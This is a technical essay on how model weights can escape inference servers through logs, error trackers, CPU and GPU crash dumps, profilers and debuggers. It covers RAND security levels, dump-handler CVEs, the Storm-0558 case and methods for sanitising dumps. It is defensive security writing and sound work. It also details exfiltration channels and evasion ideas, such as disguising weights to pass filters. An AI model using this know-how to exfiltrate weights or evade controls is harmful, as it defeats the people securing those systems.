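# Logs, telemetry, crash dumps and debugging interfaces as unintended paths for model weights

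## Where model weights sit in a serving system, and what leaves it besides answers

A trained large language model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine them, including the number of layers, their width and the order in which they compute. Software stores the weights in tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays. When a user sends text, the model converts it into numbers and multiplies these by one weight tensor after another. This produces intermediate tensors called activations, which differ with every input, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

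Companies that keep their weights private sell the use of the model through an inference API, which takes a request and returns the model's answer. The customer receives text and sometimes the probabilities of the words in it. The server also writes logs, sends measurements to monitoring services, saves the memory of programs that crash, and lets engineers inspect it when something breaks. Any data that leaves the serving system other than through the inference API is a side output. A few side outputs can contain the weights, though most contain nothing worth stealing.

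A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from their structure anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

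### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

The weights begin as files on a storage server. For this stage RAND recommends conventional protections, including 256-bit encryption, a dedicated key management system for the keys, and no copies on laptops. Copied files are useless without the key, but the weights can be read by anyone who has it and by any program for which the storage system decrypts automatically. Ordinary disk encryption decrypts automatically, so it protects the weights if the disk is stolen but does little against an intruder who has logged in.

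When the serving program starts, it fetches the files over an encrypted connection and decrypts them into host memory, the main memory used by the server's central processor (CPU). The weights are now unencrypted for the first time, and the program, the operating system, an administrator with full rights and any debugger attached to the program can read them. Programs commonly load a model piece by piece and release each piece once the graphics processor (GPU) has it, so the exposure may last only minutes. But the operating system may cache recently read files for much longer, and some operators keep part of a model in host memory permanently because their GPUs are too small for all of it.

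The weights move from host memory to the GPU over a data bus, unencrypted in standard configurations, and are stored in the GPU's global memory, its main memory. They stay there for as long as the server runs, which may be weeks. The GPU's arithmetic units need unencrypted numbers, so encryption in storage and in transit does not protect the weights there. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts tamper protection for this memory among the measures a laboratory needs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls, lists encryption at rest and in transit, secure servers and role-based access for the weights of deployed models, but no measure specific to weights in memory.

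A single GPU can rarely hold a whole model. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more, and a terabyte of weights needs eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Operators split the model by giving each GPU either a slice of every tensor or a run of consecutive layers, so each GPU's memory holds only a fragment of the model. The GPUs pass activations to one another as they compute.

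A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operator cannot read in normal operation, could protect the weights in memory. RAND's experts disagreed about much, but they agreed overwhelmingly that this was the strategic next step. Under RAND's specification, the environment generates the key for the weights and never releases it, and it runs only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response. The code must not be able to output the weights, the key or anything else. In mid-2024 RAND judged the GPU versions of this technology not yet ready for production and noted that they offered no protection against physical attack. Even in a perfect environment, the code inside can read the decrypted weights, so a crash handler or logging function in that code could still leak them.

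### What one request leaves behind

Suppose a customer sends a question of a few hundred words. The server's front end checks the account and writes the time, account, request size and outcome to the access log. Some operators also store the question and answer, to look for abuse or reproduce faults. The server then batches the question with those of other customers and updates its counters for queue length, words per second and GPU memory in use. A monitoring service collects these every few seconds. Telemetry refers to the measurements and events that a system sends out while it runs. Tracing software may also record how long each stage took.

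When the batch reaches the GPUs, the computation normally leaves little record except its duration, but engineers can use tools that record more. A profiler, which helps them find out why a program is slow, records which operations ran, how long they took and the shapes of the tensors they used. Other debugging tools write the contents of tensors to a file called a tensor dump, which can include weights as well as activations. Many serving systems also compile the model into code for the particular GPU. The compiler keeps this code in a cache and, if its debugging options are on, also writes out the intermediate versions.

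Failed requests also produce side outputs. A small failure produces an error message and a stack trace, which lists the functions running at that moment. Some reporting tools also attach the values of the variables. If the whole program fails, it may produce a crash dump, also called a core dump, which is a file holding the program's memory and state. GPUs have their own crash dumps. When an engineer connects to the server to find the cause, whatever the engineer's tools display or save is also a side output.

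The content of a request hardly matters, because it changes the activations and never the weights. Any one failed request among billions is enough to write the weights to a disk.

The table gives rough values for common configurations. Products differ, and operators change the defaults.

| Channel | Recorded by default | Can be recorded | Typical size | Usual destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and application logs | Time, account, outcome, token counts | Full questions and answers, debugging messages | Hundreds of bytes to kilobytes per request | Local files, then a central log store |
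| Metrics | Speed, queue length, memory use, error counts | Statistics of activations or weights, layer by layer | Bytes per reading | Monitoring service, sometimes an outside vendor's |
| Traces | Little or nothing | Duration of each stage, text of questions and answers | Kilobytes per request | Tracing service |
| Error reports | Message and stack trace | Values of variables, fragments of tensors | Kilobytes to megabytes | Error-tracking service, support tickets |
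| CPU crash dumps | Nothing, or the program's memory up to a limit, depending on the operating system | All of the program's host memory | Megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | Local disk, sometimes a dump server |
| GPU crash dumps | Usually nothing | GPU state and all of global memory | Megabytes to the full memory of the GPU | Local or shared disk |
| Profiler files | Nothing | Operations, timings, tensor shapes, memory addresses | Megabytes to gigabytes | Engineer's directory, shared storage |
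| Tensor dumps | Nothing | Activations and weights in full | Kilobytes to the size of the model | Local or shared disk |
| Compiler debugging files | Compiled code in a cache | Intermediate code, in some cases with weights embedded as constants | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Cache and temporary directories |
| Debugging interfaces | Health checks, version numbers | Any memory the debugger can reach | Whatever the connection can carry | Engineer's screen or computer |

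Tensor dumps, debugging interfaces and both kinds of crash dump can carry weights in bulk. Only the CPU crash dump is at all likely to do so under default settings, and only if the weights are in host memory when the program fails.

### How weights differ from a password or a signing key

Companies have long dealt with secrets that end up in the wrong file, but the remedies they developed are poorly suited to model weights. RAND cites a count of 5.5 unprotected secrets, such as passwords and access keys, per thousand code changes on GitHub.

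A password or a signing key (the secret number a company uses to certify its software or login tokens) is small enough to fit in one line of a log, and a crash dump can carry it away unnoticed. Microsoft suspected in 2023 that this had happened to one of its signing keys. Such secrets also tend to have a recognisable form, with a fixed prefix or a standard header, so a scanner can find them and blank them out. Weights in memory have no such marks. They are long runs of mostly small numbers and look much like activations. A weight file on disk usually has a header with the names of its tensors, so a scanner can find a stray copy. A memory image of one GPU out of eight, which holds an eighth of every tensor, is harder to recognise.

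After a theft the owner of a key can revoke it and issue a new one, while nobody can revoke weights.

Much of RAND's advice relies on the fact that a terabyte is hard to move without anyone noticing, but it is hard to tell how much of that terabyte a thief needs. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, so a thief could first reduce a terabyte of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. Many models are also mixtures of experts, networks with many specialised parts of which only a few work on any one word. RAND thinks that a portion of such a model, say a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is about 63 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one GPU in the example above. RAND expects further reductions and advises defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one. It is unclear whether 1 percent of the weights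 would be useful to anyone. RAND leans towards no, but warns that this may change.

A partial copy of the weights gradually loses value as more of it is missing, and nobody has measured this relationship well enough to say how much can leak safely.

### RAND's security levels and its rules for interfaces

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways to get at weights) in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The list does not name logs, dumps or debuggers. The nearest entry is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which covers backups, leftover training files and copies that someone meant to delete. A crash dump containing weights is such a copy, though nobody decided to make it.

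RAND set five security levels for defending against these attacks, each defined by the attacker a system can probably withstand. SL1 is for amateurs, and SL2 is for most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

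The rules on interfaces begin at SL3, and from that level up even authorised staff may not read the weights directly and must use a restricted route. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as an inference service that takes and returns text. They can run any code in an environment that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work without restrictions in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave.

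The "hard to abuse" requirement is stricter than it may seem. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight by its position, which looks harmless but gives a caller the whole model if repeated often enough. The same goes for code that lets an engineer run the model with an arbitrary loss function (a score of how wrong the output is) and returns the score. Even a diagnostic page that reports one number per request can fail this test. RAND also notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, satisfy none of the permitted routes "because they provide full weight access", a concern relevant to every channel in the table.

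For the environment with restricted output, RAND suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. Its example is 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a terabyte. A full dump of one 141-gigabyte GPU would use up forty years of that allowance. RAND's other example is looser than its own rule. It would give each approved researcher a gigabyte a month and cap the number of accounts at, for example, fifty, which allows 600 gigabytes a year in all. Fifty colluding or compromised accounts could move the 4-bit copy in five months. That many bad accounts at once is improbable, but a limit that relies on this is weaker than a limit on total output.

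At SL4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforces the limit, which covers every connection out of the protected area. The suggested total is 5 percent a year, and logs and telemetry would have to fit under it along with the answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and only a small burden on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive to it. Side outputs are a large reason the dispute is hard to settle, since a company that has never counted the bytes in its dumps and profiler files cannot know how much a limit would disrupt its work.

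### Accidents, stored data and deliberate recording

Weights can leak through a side output without an attacker. For example, a server might crash and write its dump to a shared disk, and someone might then attach the dump to a support ticket or copy it to a storage area with the wrong permissions. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that granted more access than intended. According to RAND, more than 11 percent of over 20,000 publicly recorded US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. The risk of such accidents depends mostly on the default settings and where the output is sent.

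An intruder may also reach the stores where dumps and logs are kept without touching the machines that hold the weights. These stores are often open to more employees than the production servers are, and outside vendors run some of them. RAND bars every third-party service from access to the weights at SL3, and a vendor that receives dumps containing weights has such access, whatever its contract says. An intruder who reaches only the stores gets only what the system has already written there, so recording little and deleting it soon limits what can be stolen.

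Neither helps against an attacker who can change the configuration. Someone with an engineer's credentials, or with control of the serving program, can turn on a tensor dump or attach a debugger and create the file that did not exist before. The relevant column in the table is then the one for what can be recorded, and the defence has to be removing the feature, requiring a second person to approve its use, or imposing a limit on output that software cannot lift. The attacker may not need to turn on the feature personally. RAND describes intruders who deliberately disrupt a critical service, expecting that staff in a hurry will connect debugging devices to a system meant to stay isolated.

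An attack of that kind takes skill and patience inside a defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. But attackers already use AI against real targets, including the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

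No company is publicly known to have lost model weights through a log, a dump or a debugger. The two leaks that RAND mentions, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, both involved copies that the companies had given to outsiders. The closest thing to a precedent is LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that researchers published in January 2024. It let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. This was a laboratory finding, and nobody is known to have stolen a model with it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the state attacks they know about, and a company whose weights went out in a forgotten crash dump might not know either.

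## Crash dumps from processors and GPUs

Engineers open a crash dump in a debugger to see what a program was doing when it failed. They often do this hours after the crash and on another machine. They can learn more from a dump that holds more memory, so crash tools tend to save a lot of it. On a model server, most of that memory is weights, although their values are seldom related to the fault.

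### From fault to file on Linux

Model servers generally run Linux. A crash begins when the processor reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, such as a read from an address the program does not own. The processor then passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which sends the program a signal. By default, certain signals end the program and produce a core dump, according to the Linux manual page *core(5)*.

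A kernel setting, core_pattern, determines where the dump goes. If it holds a plain file name, the kernel writes the file itself, by default in the program's working directory. If it begins with a pipe symbol, the kernel starts a separate program, called a handler, and passes the dump to it. The kernel developer Christian Brauner has since added a mode that sends the dump through a local socket to a program that is already running. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora use the handler systemd-coredump by default, according to the security firm Qualys (2025), while Ubuntu uses Apport. Systemd-coredump typically compresses the dump and keeps it on the local disk. A company can also install its own handler to upload dumps to a central store, so that engineers don't need to log in to the server.

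Many operators run their serving software in containers, groups of processes that share the host's kernel but see their own file system and network. With a plain file name, the kernel resolves the path as the crashed program would, so it writes the dump inside the container, and the dump usually disappears with the container. A handler runs on the host as root (the administrator account with full rights), so the dump leaves the container. According to *coredump.conf(5)*, the manual page for systemd-coredump's settings, this happens even if the operator turns off the option that lets systemd-coredump look inside the container. For security, systemd's developers prefer that containers process their own dumps, and they provide a setting for this.

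If a company blocks all traffic except answers from leaving the container that holds the weights, the block does not cover the crash dump handler, which runs outside the container. A virtual machine is safer in this respect because it has its own kernel, so a program's dump stays inside until something in the virtual machine sends it out.

### Keeping weights out of a CPU dump

A CPU dump does not include the GPU's global memory, because Linux never dumps the memory-mapped pages a program uses to access a device. A CPU dump can therefore expose the weights only while they are in host memory, which on most servers means during loading.

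The best-known control is the core size limit, which administrators set to zero to turn dumps off. This works when the kernel writes the file itself. But the kernel does not enforce the limit when it pipes the dump to a handler, which is the usual arrangement on the distributions above, so the handler must apply it. Systemd-coredump receives the limit from the kernel and skips the dump if it is zero, but a handler that a company wrote itself may not check. If the limit allows dumps, systemd-coredump by default saves up to 32 gigabytes per dump on a 64-bit system. Even with its option not to store dumps, it writes each dump to disk to extract a stack trace and deletes it afterwards, according to Debian's copy of the manual. To keep dumps off the disk with this option, the operator must also set the largest size for processing to zero, which leaves only a log entry, according to Arch Linux's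 *coredump.conf(5)*.

Another kernel setting, coredump_filter, controls which types of memory a dump includes. By default, the dump includes anonymous memory, which a program allocates for itself, and omits file-backed memory, which the program maps from a file on disk. If a loader maps the weight file and copies it straight to the GPU, the default dump omits the weights. If it reads the file into a buffer or converts the numbers to another format on the way, the weights are in anonymous memory and the dump includes them. The dump also includes the weights if the serving program decrypts them itself, because there is no decrypted file to map. Encrypting the weight files is sensible for other reasons, but under the default filter it makes a crash during loading more likely to expose them.

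For finer control, a program can mark regions of its own memory with the MADV_DONTDUMP flag, and the kernel then omits them from the dump regardless of the filter setting. This suits weights well, because a loader allocates a few very large buffers and can mark each one before filling it. But the loader must also mark the memory it uses for copies, which it may make when it reorders a tensor, shrinks it to 8 bits or stages it in a temporary buffer. Some of that memory belongs to libraries whose developers had no reason to think about dumps.

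The least selective control is PR_SET_DUMPABLE, a call that a program can use to stop the kernel from dumping it at all. The call also blocks debuggers that run without administrator rights. Engineers lose every CPU dump of that program, including the useful ones. A worker process that executes a new program file must make the call again, because the kernel resets the setting.

All these controls protect well against accidents, but not against an intruder with root access, who can change the kernel settings or replace the handler.

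### The 2025 flaws in two dump handlers

The handler also controls who may read a stored dump, and it can give access to the wrong user. Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) described similar flaws in both handlers, Apport (CVE-2025-5054) and systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598). Some Linux programs run with more rights than the user who starts them, for example to check a password against the system's list. The handler is supposed to keep their dumps from that user. But it identified a crashed program by its process number, and an attacker could replace the crashed process with a harmless one under the same number before the handler checked. The handler then gave the attacker access to the privileged program's dump.

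Qualys obtained password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to guess) through both handlers. It could read only the first 64 kilobytes of a dump through Apport. It later found a more powerful attack on systemd-coredump, which did not check the mark that the kernel puts on sensitive processes. Qualys used this attack to read the memory of system services that had started as root and then switched to an ordinary user's account, and recovered half of the private key that identifies a server to people who log in remotely. The fix was to check the mark in every case and to give the handler a reference to the crashed process that no replacement can take over. Until administrators could install the fix, they could turn off dumps for all such programs.

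*Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (Galland, 2025) reports that Ubuntu's maintainers scored the vulnerabilities 4.7 out of 10, a medium rating, because an attacker needs an account on the machine and some skill. The direct danger to model weights is smaller still. A model server that always runs under its own service account is not one of the two kinds of program that Qualys attacked, and 64 kilobytes hold about 32,000 16-bit weights out of many billions.

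Researchers had already published four attacks on Apport that used the same race between crash and lookup, with CVE numbers from 2015 to 2021. Apport's developers then added checks against the race, but Qualys found one of them useless. A crash handler is a privileged program that processes the memory of any program that crashes, so a design that relies on it to keep weights from other users needs a handler with a better security record. Even a correct handler normally lets users read the dumps of their own programs. An intruder who takes over the model server's account may therefore find dumps from before the break-in, possibly including some from a crash during model loading.

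### How a GPU dump works

Weights are usually in the GPU's global memory, and a GPU dump can copy them from there. NVIDIA's dump feature is part of CUDA, the company's software platform for running programs on its GPUs. Dumps are off by default. An error on the GPU then makes the program's context (its memory, code and state on that GPU) unusable but doesn't produce a dump. Engineers turn dumps on with an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts.

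When dumps are enabled, a faulty memory access triggers an exception in the GPU, and the driver stops the computation and writes the GPU's state to a file. By default, this file includes all the memory regions that the driver can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. The driver also aborts the host program by default, which triggers an ordinary CPU dump through the steps described above, so one variable can produce two files. The GPU file contains the tensors' values, while the host program's memory contains a list of their names, shapes and positions in GPU memory. If the CPU dump includes that list, a thief doesn't have to guess where one tensor ends and the next begins. The values are easy to read back. A 2022 blog post by zdevito demonstrates how NVIDIA's standard debugger shows values from global memory in a dump, even for a program compiled without debugging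 information.

vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), an article of August 2025 by Kaichao You, a developer of that widely used open-source serving program, recommends the feature for finding faulty memory accesses. The ordinary error message is of little use for this, because the GPU works independently of the host program and the error surfaces later, in some unrelated function. A full dump of a large model is impractical, in You's view, at "hundreds of GiB of data". Kaichao You therefore sets flags that leave out global memory, the GPU's smaller memories and some of the compiled code, and finds that the rest is still enough to identify the function that failed. For that purpose the engineer needs no weights at all.

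The flags have some gaps. NVIDIA says the flag for global memory omits global data "that does not belong to any context", which, read literally, would leave the weights in the dump. In practice the flag seems to leave out all global memory. A sample log in Kaichao You's follow-up article, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, records zero bytes of it. That log came from a tiny test program, so a company should test the flag with its own driver and model. NVIDIA lists no flag for the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers the GPU's arithmetic units are working on. Another NVIDIA flag suppresses the file altogether and only logs the details of the error, which is the better choice where the log is informative enough.

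A serving program cannot reliably turn off its own GPU dumps. It can change the dump settings through CUDA, but environment variables set before CUDA starts permanently override those changes. NVIDIA chose this precedence to avoid disrupting engineers who already relied on the variables. Whoever writes the launch configuration therefore has final control over the dump settings. A careful operator would have the serving program refuse to start if it finds such a variable, and would put changes to the launch configuration through the same review as code changes.

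A dump also does not require a fault. Engineers can enable a second option, also off by default, that lets anyone with write access to a particular pipe on the server request a dump of the running GPU. You recommends it for programs that hang, because they never produce an error.

Ordinary operations can also trigger dumps. In programs that span several GPUs, each GPU can map the memory of the others. If one exits before the rest during a shutdown, an access to its memory can register as illegal, and You warns engineers not to mistake this for a real bug. On a server with dumps enabled and no skip flags, a routine restart could write weights to disk. Some real failures leave no dump, including hardware faults, errors on the link between GPUs and requests for more memory than the GPU has.

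You advises against enabling GPU dumps in production because the extra error checks slow the GPU down. This advice suits a company that guards its weights, but the reason for it would disappear if NVIDIA made the checks faster. Rare faults also tempt engineers to leave dumps on in production. You describes a fault in vLLM that was hard to reproduce, and zdevito turned to dumps because a rare fault may not reappear when an engineer reruns the program under a debugger. You also suggests sending the dumps to persistent storage, since a container's files are lost when it fails. This is clearly right for debugging, but if someone forgets the skip flags, the weights end up in a directory that outlasts the server.

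### How much of a model one dump holds

Full dumps of all eight GPUs in a server, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, total at most 640 gigabytes. Sending 640 gigabytes (5,120 gigabits) over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 512 seconds. The table compares this with smaller dumps. Its figure for registers assumes an NVIDIA H100, which has 132 processing units with 256 kilobytes of registers each.

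| Dump | Largest size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Weights in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, all skip flags set | About 35 MB of register contents | 0.03 seconds | Scattered fragments at most |
| One host program, systemd-coredump's default limit | 34 GB (32 GiB) | 27 seconds | Whatever was in host memory |
| One GPU in full | 80 GB | 64 seconds | About an eighth |
| All eight GPUs in full | 640 GB | 512 seconds | All |

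As You notes, 640 gigabytes is a nuisance to store and open, but the size gives little protection inside a data centre. AI servers often have network links of 400 gigabits per second, which would carry the whole set in 13 seconds. The size helps more at the outer edge of the network, where even a single 80-gigabyte file has a good chance of triggering an alarm for unusual traffic volumes.

An eighth of a model is of little use by itself if each GPU holds a slice of every tensor, because every computation is then missing seven-eighths of its numbers. If each GPU instead holds a run of consecutive layers, the thief gets some complete layers but still cannot run the model. This protection weakens as dumps accumulate, because a company runs many copies of a popular model, usually split in the same way. The third GPU of one server then holds the same weights as the third GPU of every other, so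 a thief can collect dumps from different servers until they have one for each of the eight positions. If every crash hits a random position, a full set takes 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 22, dumps on average. A large fleet with full dumps enabled might soon produce that many. Deleting old dumps promptly keeps them from accumulating, even if nobody knows which ones contain weights.

GPU memory not used for weights mostly holds intermediate results for requests in progress, which derive from customers' text. A full GPU dump therefore also leaks customer data, and a company's privacy rules may already forbid such dumps even if it has given little thought to weight theft.

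### Storm-0558 and the crash dump that nobody found

Many people who warn about secrets in crash dumps cite the Storm-0558 case. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese state, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate error in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

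*Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (6 September 2023) describes what Microsoft considered the most probable way the group obtained the key. The system that signs consumer logins crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove secrets from dumps, but a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) left the key in, and checks on the production side missed it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where a credential scanner also missed the key. The group later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs from the time that could have proved the theft.

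The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the intrusion and found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had been in a crash dump or stolen from one. Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically possible, according to the Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Soon after publishing its account, Microsoft realised it was inaccurate. It told the Board so in November 2023, but corrected the account publicly only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a rogue insider and a quantum computer, and had not established which was true by the end of the review.

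Microsoft corrected four points in its account. It had found no dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it contained the key. No rule prohibited moving dumps out at the time, but doing so was not the standard procedure that the first version had suggested. The credential scanners also had limitations, which Microsoft promised to address as it discovered them. Its leading hypothesis remained that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the group found it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account.

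Microsoft has withdrawn the version of events in which dump redaction failed, so the case is not a documented theft through a crash dump. By its own account, though, Microsoft had no rule against carrying crash dumps out of a highly isolated production network. The engineer's account was also a weakness. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft bought the engineer's company in 2020 and issued the engineer corporate credentials after the group had already compromised the engineer's device. Microsoft could neither confirm nor rule out the dump theory, partly because it had not kept the logs. To avoid the same uncertainty about its weights, a company would have to record every dump, who copied it and where, and keep those records for years.

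Microsoft's standard debugging process now prohibits removing dumps from production. This is a stronger remedy than a better scanner, especially for weights, which have no recognisable form in memory. But engineers still need a way to examine dumps within production.

### Removing secrets before a dump leaves

Researchers have looked for ways to make crash dumps safe enough to send, mostly to keep users' passwords and documents from software vendors. Three designs represent the main approaches, and they differ in how well they handle tensors.

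*Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) describes a tool for keeping sensitive data out of crash reports from C programs. The programmer labels sensitive variables in the source code, and an analysis finds other variables that might receive their data. The tool then rewrites the program to keep all of these variables in a separate region of memory, which it leaves out of the crash report. It added little running time and required little work from programmers beyond the labels.

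The central idea transfers well to weights, which enter the program in one place and fill large buffers. This makes them easy to keep in their own region, which MADV_DONTDUMP can omit from a dump on the host. The analysis is harder to transfer because every activation and every answer depends on the weights. A tool that follows the data strictly would label nearly everything the model computes as sensitive, so somebody has to decide where to stop applying the label. A serving program also mixes Python, C++ and GPU code, much of it from outside suppliers, while *Scrash* handled C. The GPU has no equivalent of the separate region, because NVIDIA's flags select kinds of memory and cannot single out one buffer. Leaving the weights out of a GPU dump therefore means leaving out the rest of global memory too.

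*Better Bug Reporting with Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes another approach, which replaces the user's data with a generated substitute. The system traces the failed run and collects the conditions that the input had to satisfy for the program to take the same path to the same crash. A solver then finds a different input that satisfies them, which the vendor can use to reproduce the bug. The system also measures how much information about the original input the report still reveals, which was very little in tests on real errors in real programs.

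No solver could do this for a large model's arithmetic, with its billions of operations on decimal numbers, but there is hardly any need. The path of a serving program depends mostly on tensor shapes, settings and request lengths, and very little on the values of the weights. In an example from You's article, a GPU function in vLLM assumed that two dimensions of a model were equal, and it crashed on a model for which they differed. Random weights of the same shapes would have caused the same crash. Substitute weights should reproduce many memory faults of this kind, and they contain no secret except the architecture. They fail for faults that depend on the numerical values, such as overflows. They may also fail for mixtures of experts, in which the weights help determine how much work each part of the model receives. Only the operators of large models know how often such faults occur in production,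 and they have not published this information.

*Desensitization* (2020), by Ding, Hu and colleagues, processes a dump after it is created. It keeps data that helps explain a bug or an attack, such as memory addresses and the memory allocator's bookkeeping, and overwrites the rest with zeros. In crashes of browsers and other programs, it removed about 80 percent of the non-zero bytes from full core dumps and about half from the smaller dumps that some programs send instead.

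This design suits host memory best of the three because it removes whatever it does not recognise as useful, so it does not need to recognise weights. A filter that looks for valid addresses would also discard almost all weights, since a run of small 16-bit numbers rarely has the bit pattern of an address. The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to model servers, where weights might make up most of the dump and the share removed should be higher. The method has two weaknesses. The filter has to read the whole dump, so it must run inside the protected area and is part of the software that the operator has to trust. It also relies on rules of thumb about what useful data looks like, and an attacker who controls the serving program could disguise weights as addresses to get them past the filter. The method looks strong against accidental leaks, but a limit on the size of the cleaned dump would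 do more against deliberate ones.

The simplest way to protect weights is to collect only what an engineer needs. A stack trace, the tensor shapes, the software versions and the GPU's error record take up kilobytes. If they do not explain the fault, the engineer can try to reproduce it with random weights. Only faults that remain unexplained justify dumping memory that holds the real weights.

### Encrypted dumps and the holder of the key

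In those cases the operator can encrypt the dump. The FreeBSD operating system has an option to do this for dumps of its own kernel. The machine encrypts the dump with a one-time key, then encrypts that key with a public key that the administrator has installed. Decrypting the dump requires the matching private key, which the administrator keeps somewhere else. An intruder who later breaks into the server, or into the store where the dumps accumulate, will not find the key needed to decrypt them.

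A handler on Linux could do the same if it encrypted the data as it arrived. Systemd-coredump first writes the dump to disk to process it, so encrypting the stored file afterwards would be too late. A GPU dump does not pass through this handler because the driver writes it directly to a file. The operator would need to point the driver at storage that encrypts every write and cannot decrypt the data on its own. Ordinary disk encryption does not meet that condition.

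Security then depends on who holds the private key. If every on-call engineer has a copy, the dumps are about as safe as the engineers' laptops, and encryption protects only against someone who steals the files without a key. If an outside vendor that helps with GPU faults holds the key, the vendor has access to the weights, which RAND's rules forbid from SL3 up. A small security team is a better holder, particularly if two members must act together, although engineers may then wait hours for a dump during an outage. The strictest choice is to release the key only to a machine whose software has been verified, and to let that software return only a stack trace or a few chosen values. No person would then hold a readable copy of the dump, but the analysis software would have to meet RAND's "hard to abuse" requirement, like any other interface to the weights.

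The public key also needs protection. An attacker who can replace it on the server will receive dumps that only the attacker can decrypt, but that look properly encrypted to the operator. The key should therefore be stored in the signed software image with the rest of the server's configuration, so that someone who can only edit a settings file cannot change it.

Encryption also helps with deletion. Stolen weights stay useful for as long as the model does, so a thief who copies an encrypted dump today could still benefit if the private key leaks next year. If the operator uses a new key pair each week and destroys the old private key after explaining that week's crashes, every copy of those dumps becomes unreadable, including copies the operator does not know about.

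## Error messages, logs and monitoring pipelines

Operators can turn off crash dumps, but hardly any would run a fleet of model servers without logs. A normal log entry contains no weights, and even one that leaks them usually contains only a few dozen. The logging pipeline is the larger danger, because it carries data off every server all day and more people can read logs than crash dumps. An intruder can also use the pipeline to send out data that no ordinary error would produce.

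### How a Python exception becomes a log entry

Developers write much of the software around a model in Python. When a Python function cannot continue, it raises an exception, an object that holds the type of error and a message. Python then leaves the function and works back through the functions that called it until it reaches code that handles the exception. On the way it builds a traceback, which lists those functions with their file names and line numbers. Each entry also points to the function's local variables, so the handler can still read any tensor the failing code was using.

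Python's standard logging module does not record those variables. It writes the time, severity, error type, error message and stack trace to a file or to the program's output. Values enter the log only through the message, whose wording a programmer wrote in advance. A message such as "Expected 8,192 columns, got 4,096" is harmless, but one that includes the tensor itself may not be.

Error-reporting tools also collect variables, because engineers can often identify a fault immediately from a variable's value. In an example from Rollbar's *Local variable values in stack traces*, an engineer saw the cause in one variable and committed a fix two minutes after opening the notification. When a company enables this feature, Rollbar collects the arguments of every function in the stack trace and all local variables of functions in the company's own code. PostHog's *Code variables in Python* describes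 a similar feature that a company has to turn on. The logging library structlog leaves variables out of its records by default.

Sentry is a popular error-tracking service. According to its *Data Collected for Python*, which covers version 3, by default the Python client sends the names and values of local variables with the unhandled exceptions it reports, without scrubbing the values. A company using the client can turn this collection off. The client also reports every error rather than a sample, according to *Options for Python*.

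The code that prepares this data is public, and Debian's copy of *serializer.py* is from version 2.22. The client takes up to 10 items from each list or dictionary and unpacks nested ones to a depth of five levels. A tensor is neither a list nor a dictionary, so the client stores the text an engineer would see after printing it. The client can get a tensor's values this way after an ordinary Python error, such as a mismatch between two tensors' shapes. After a GPU fault, it probably gets no values, because PyTorch has to read GPU memory to print them. Most serving programs use PyTorch for tensors.

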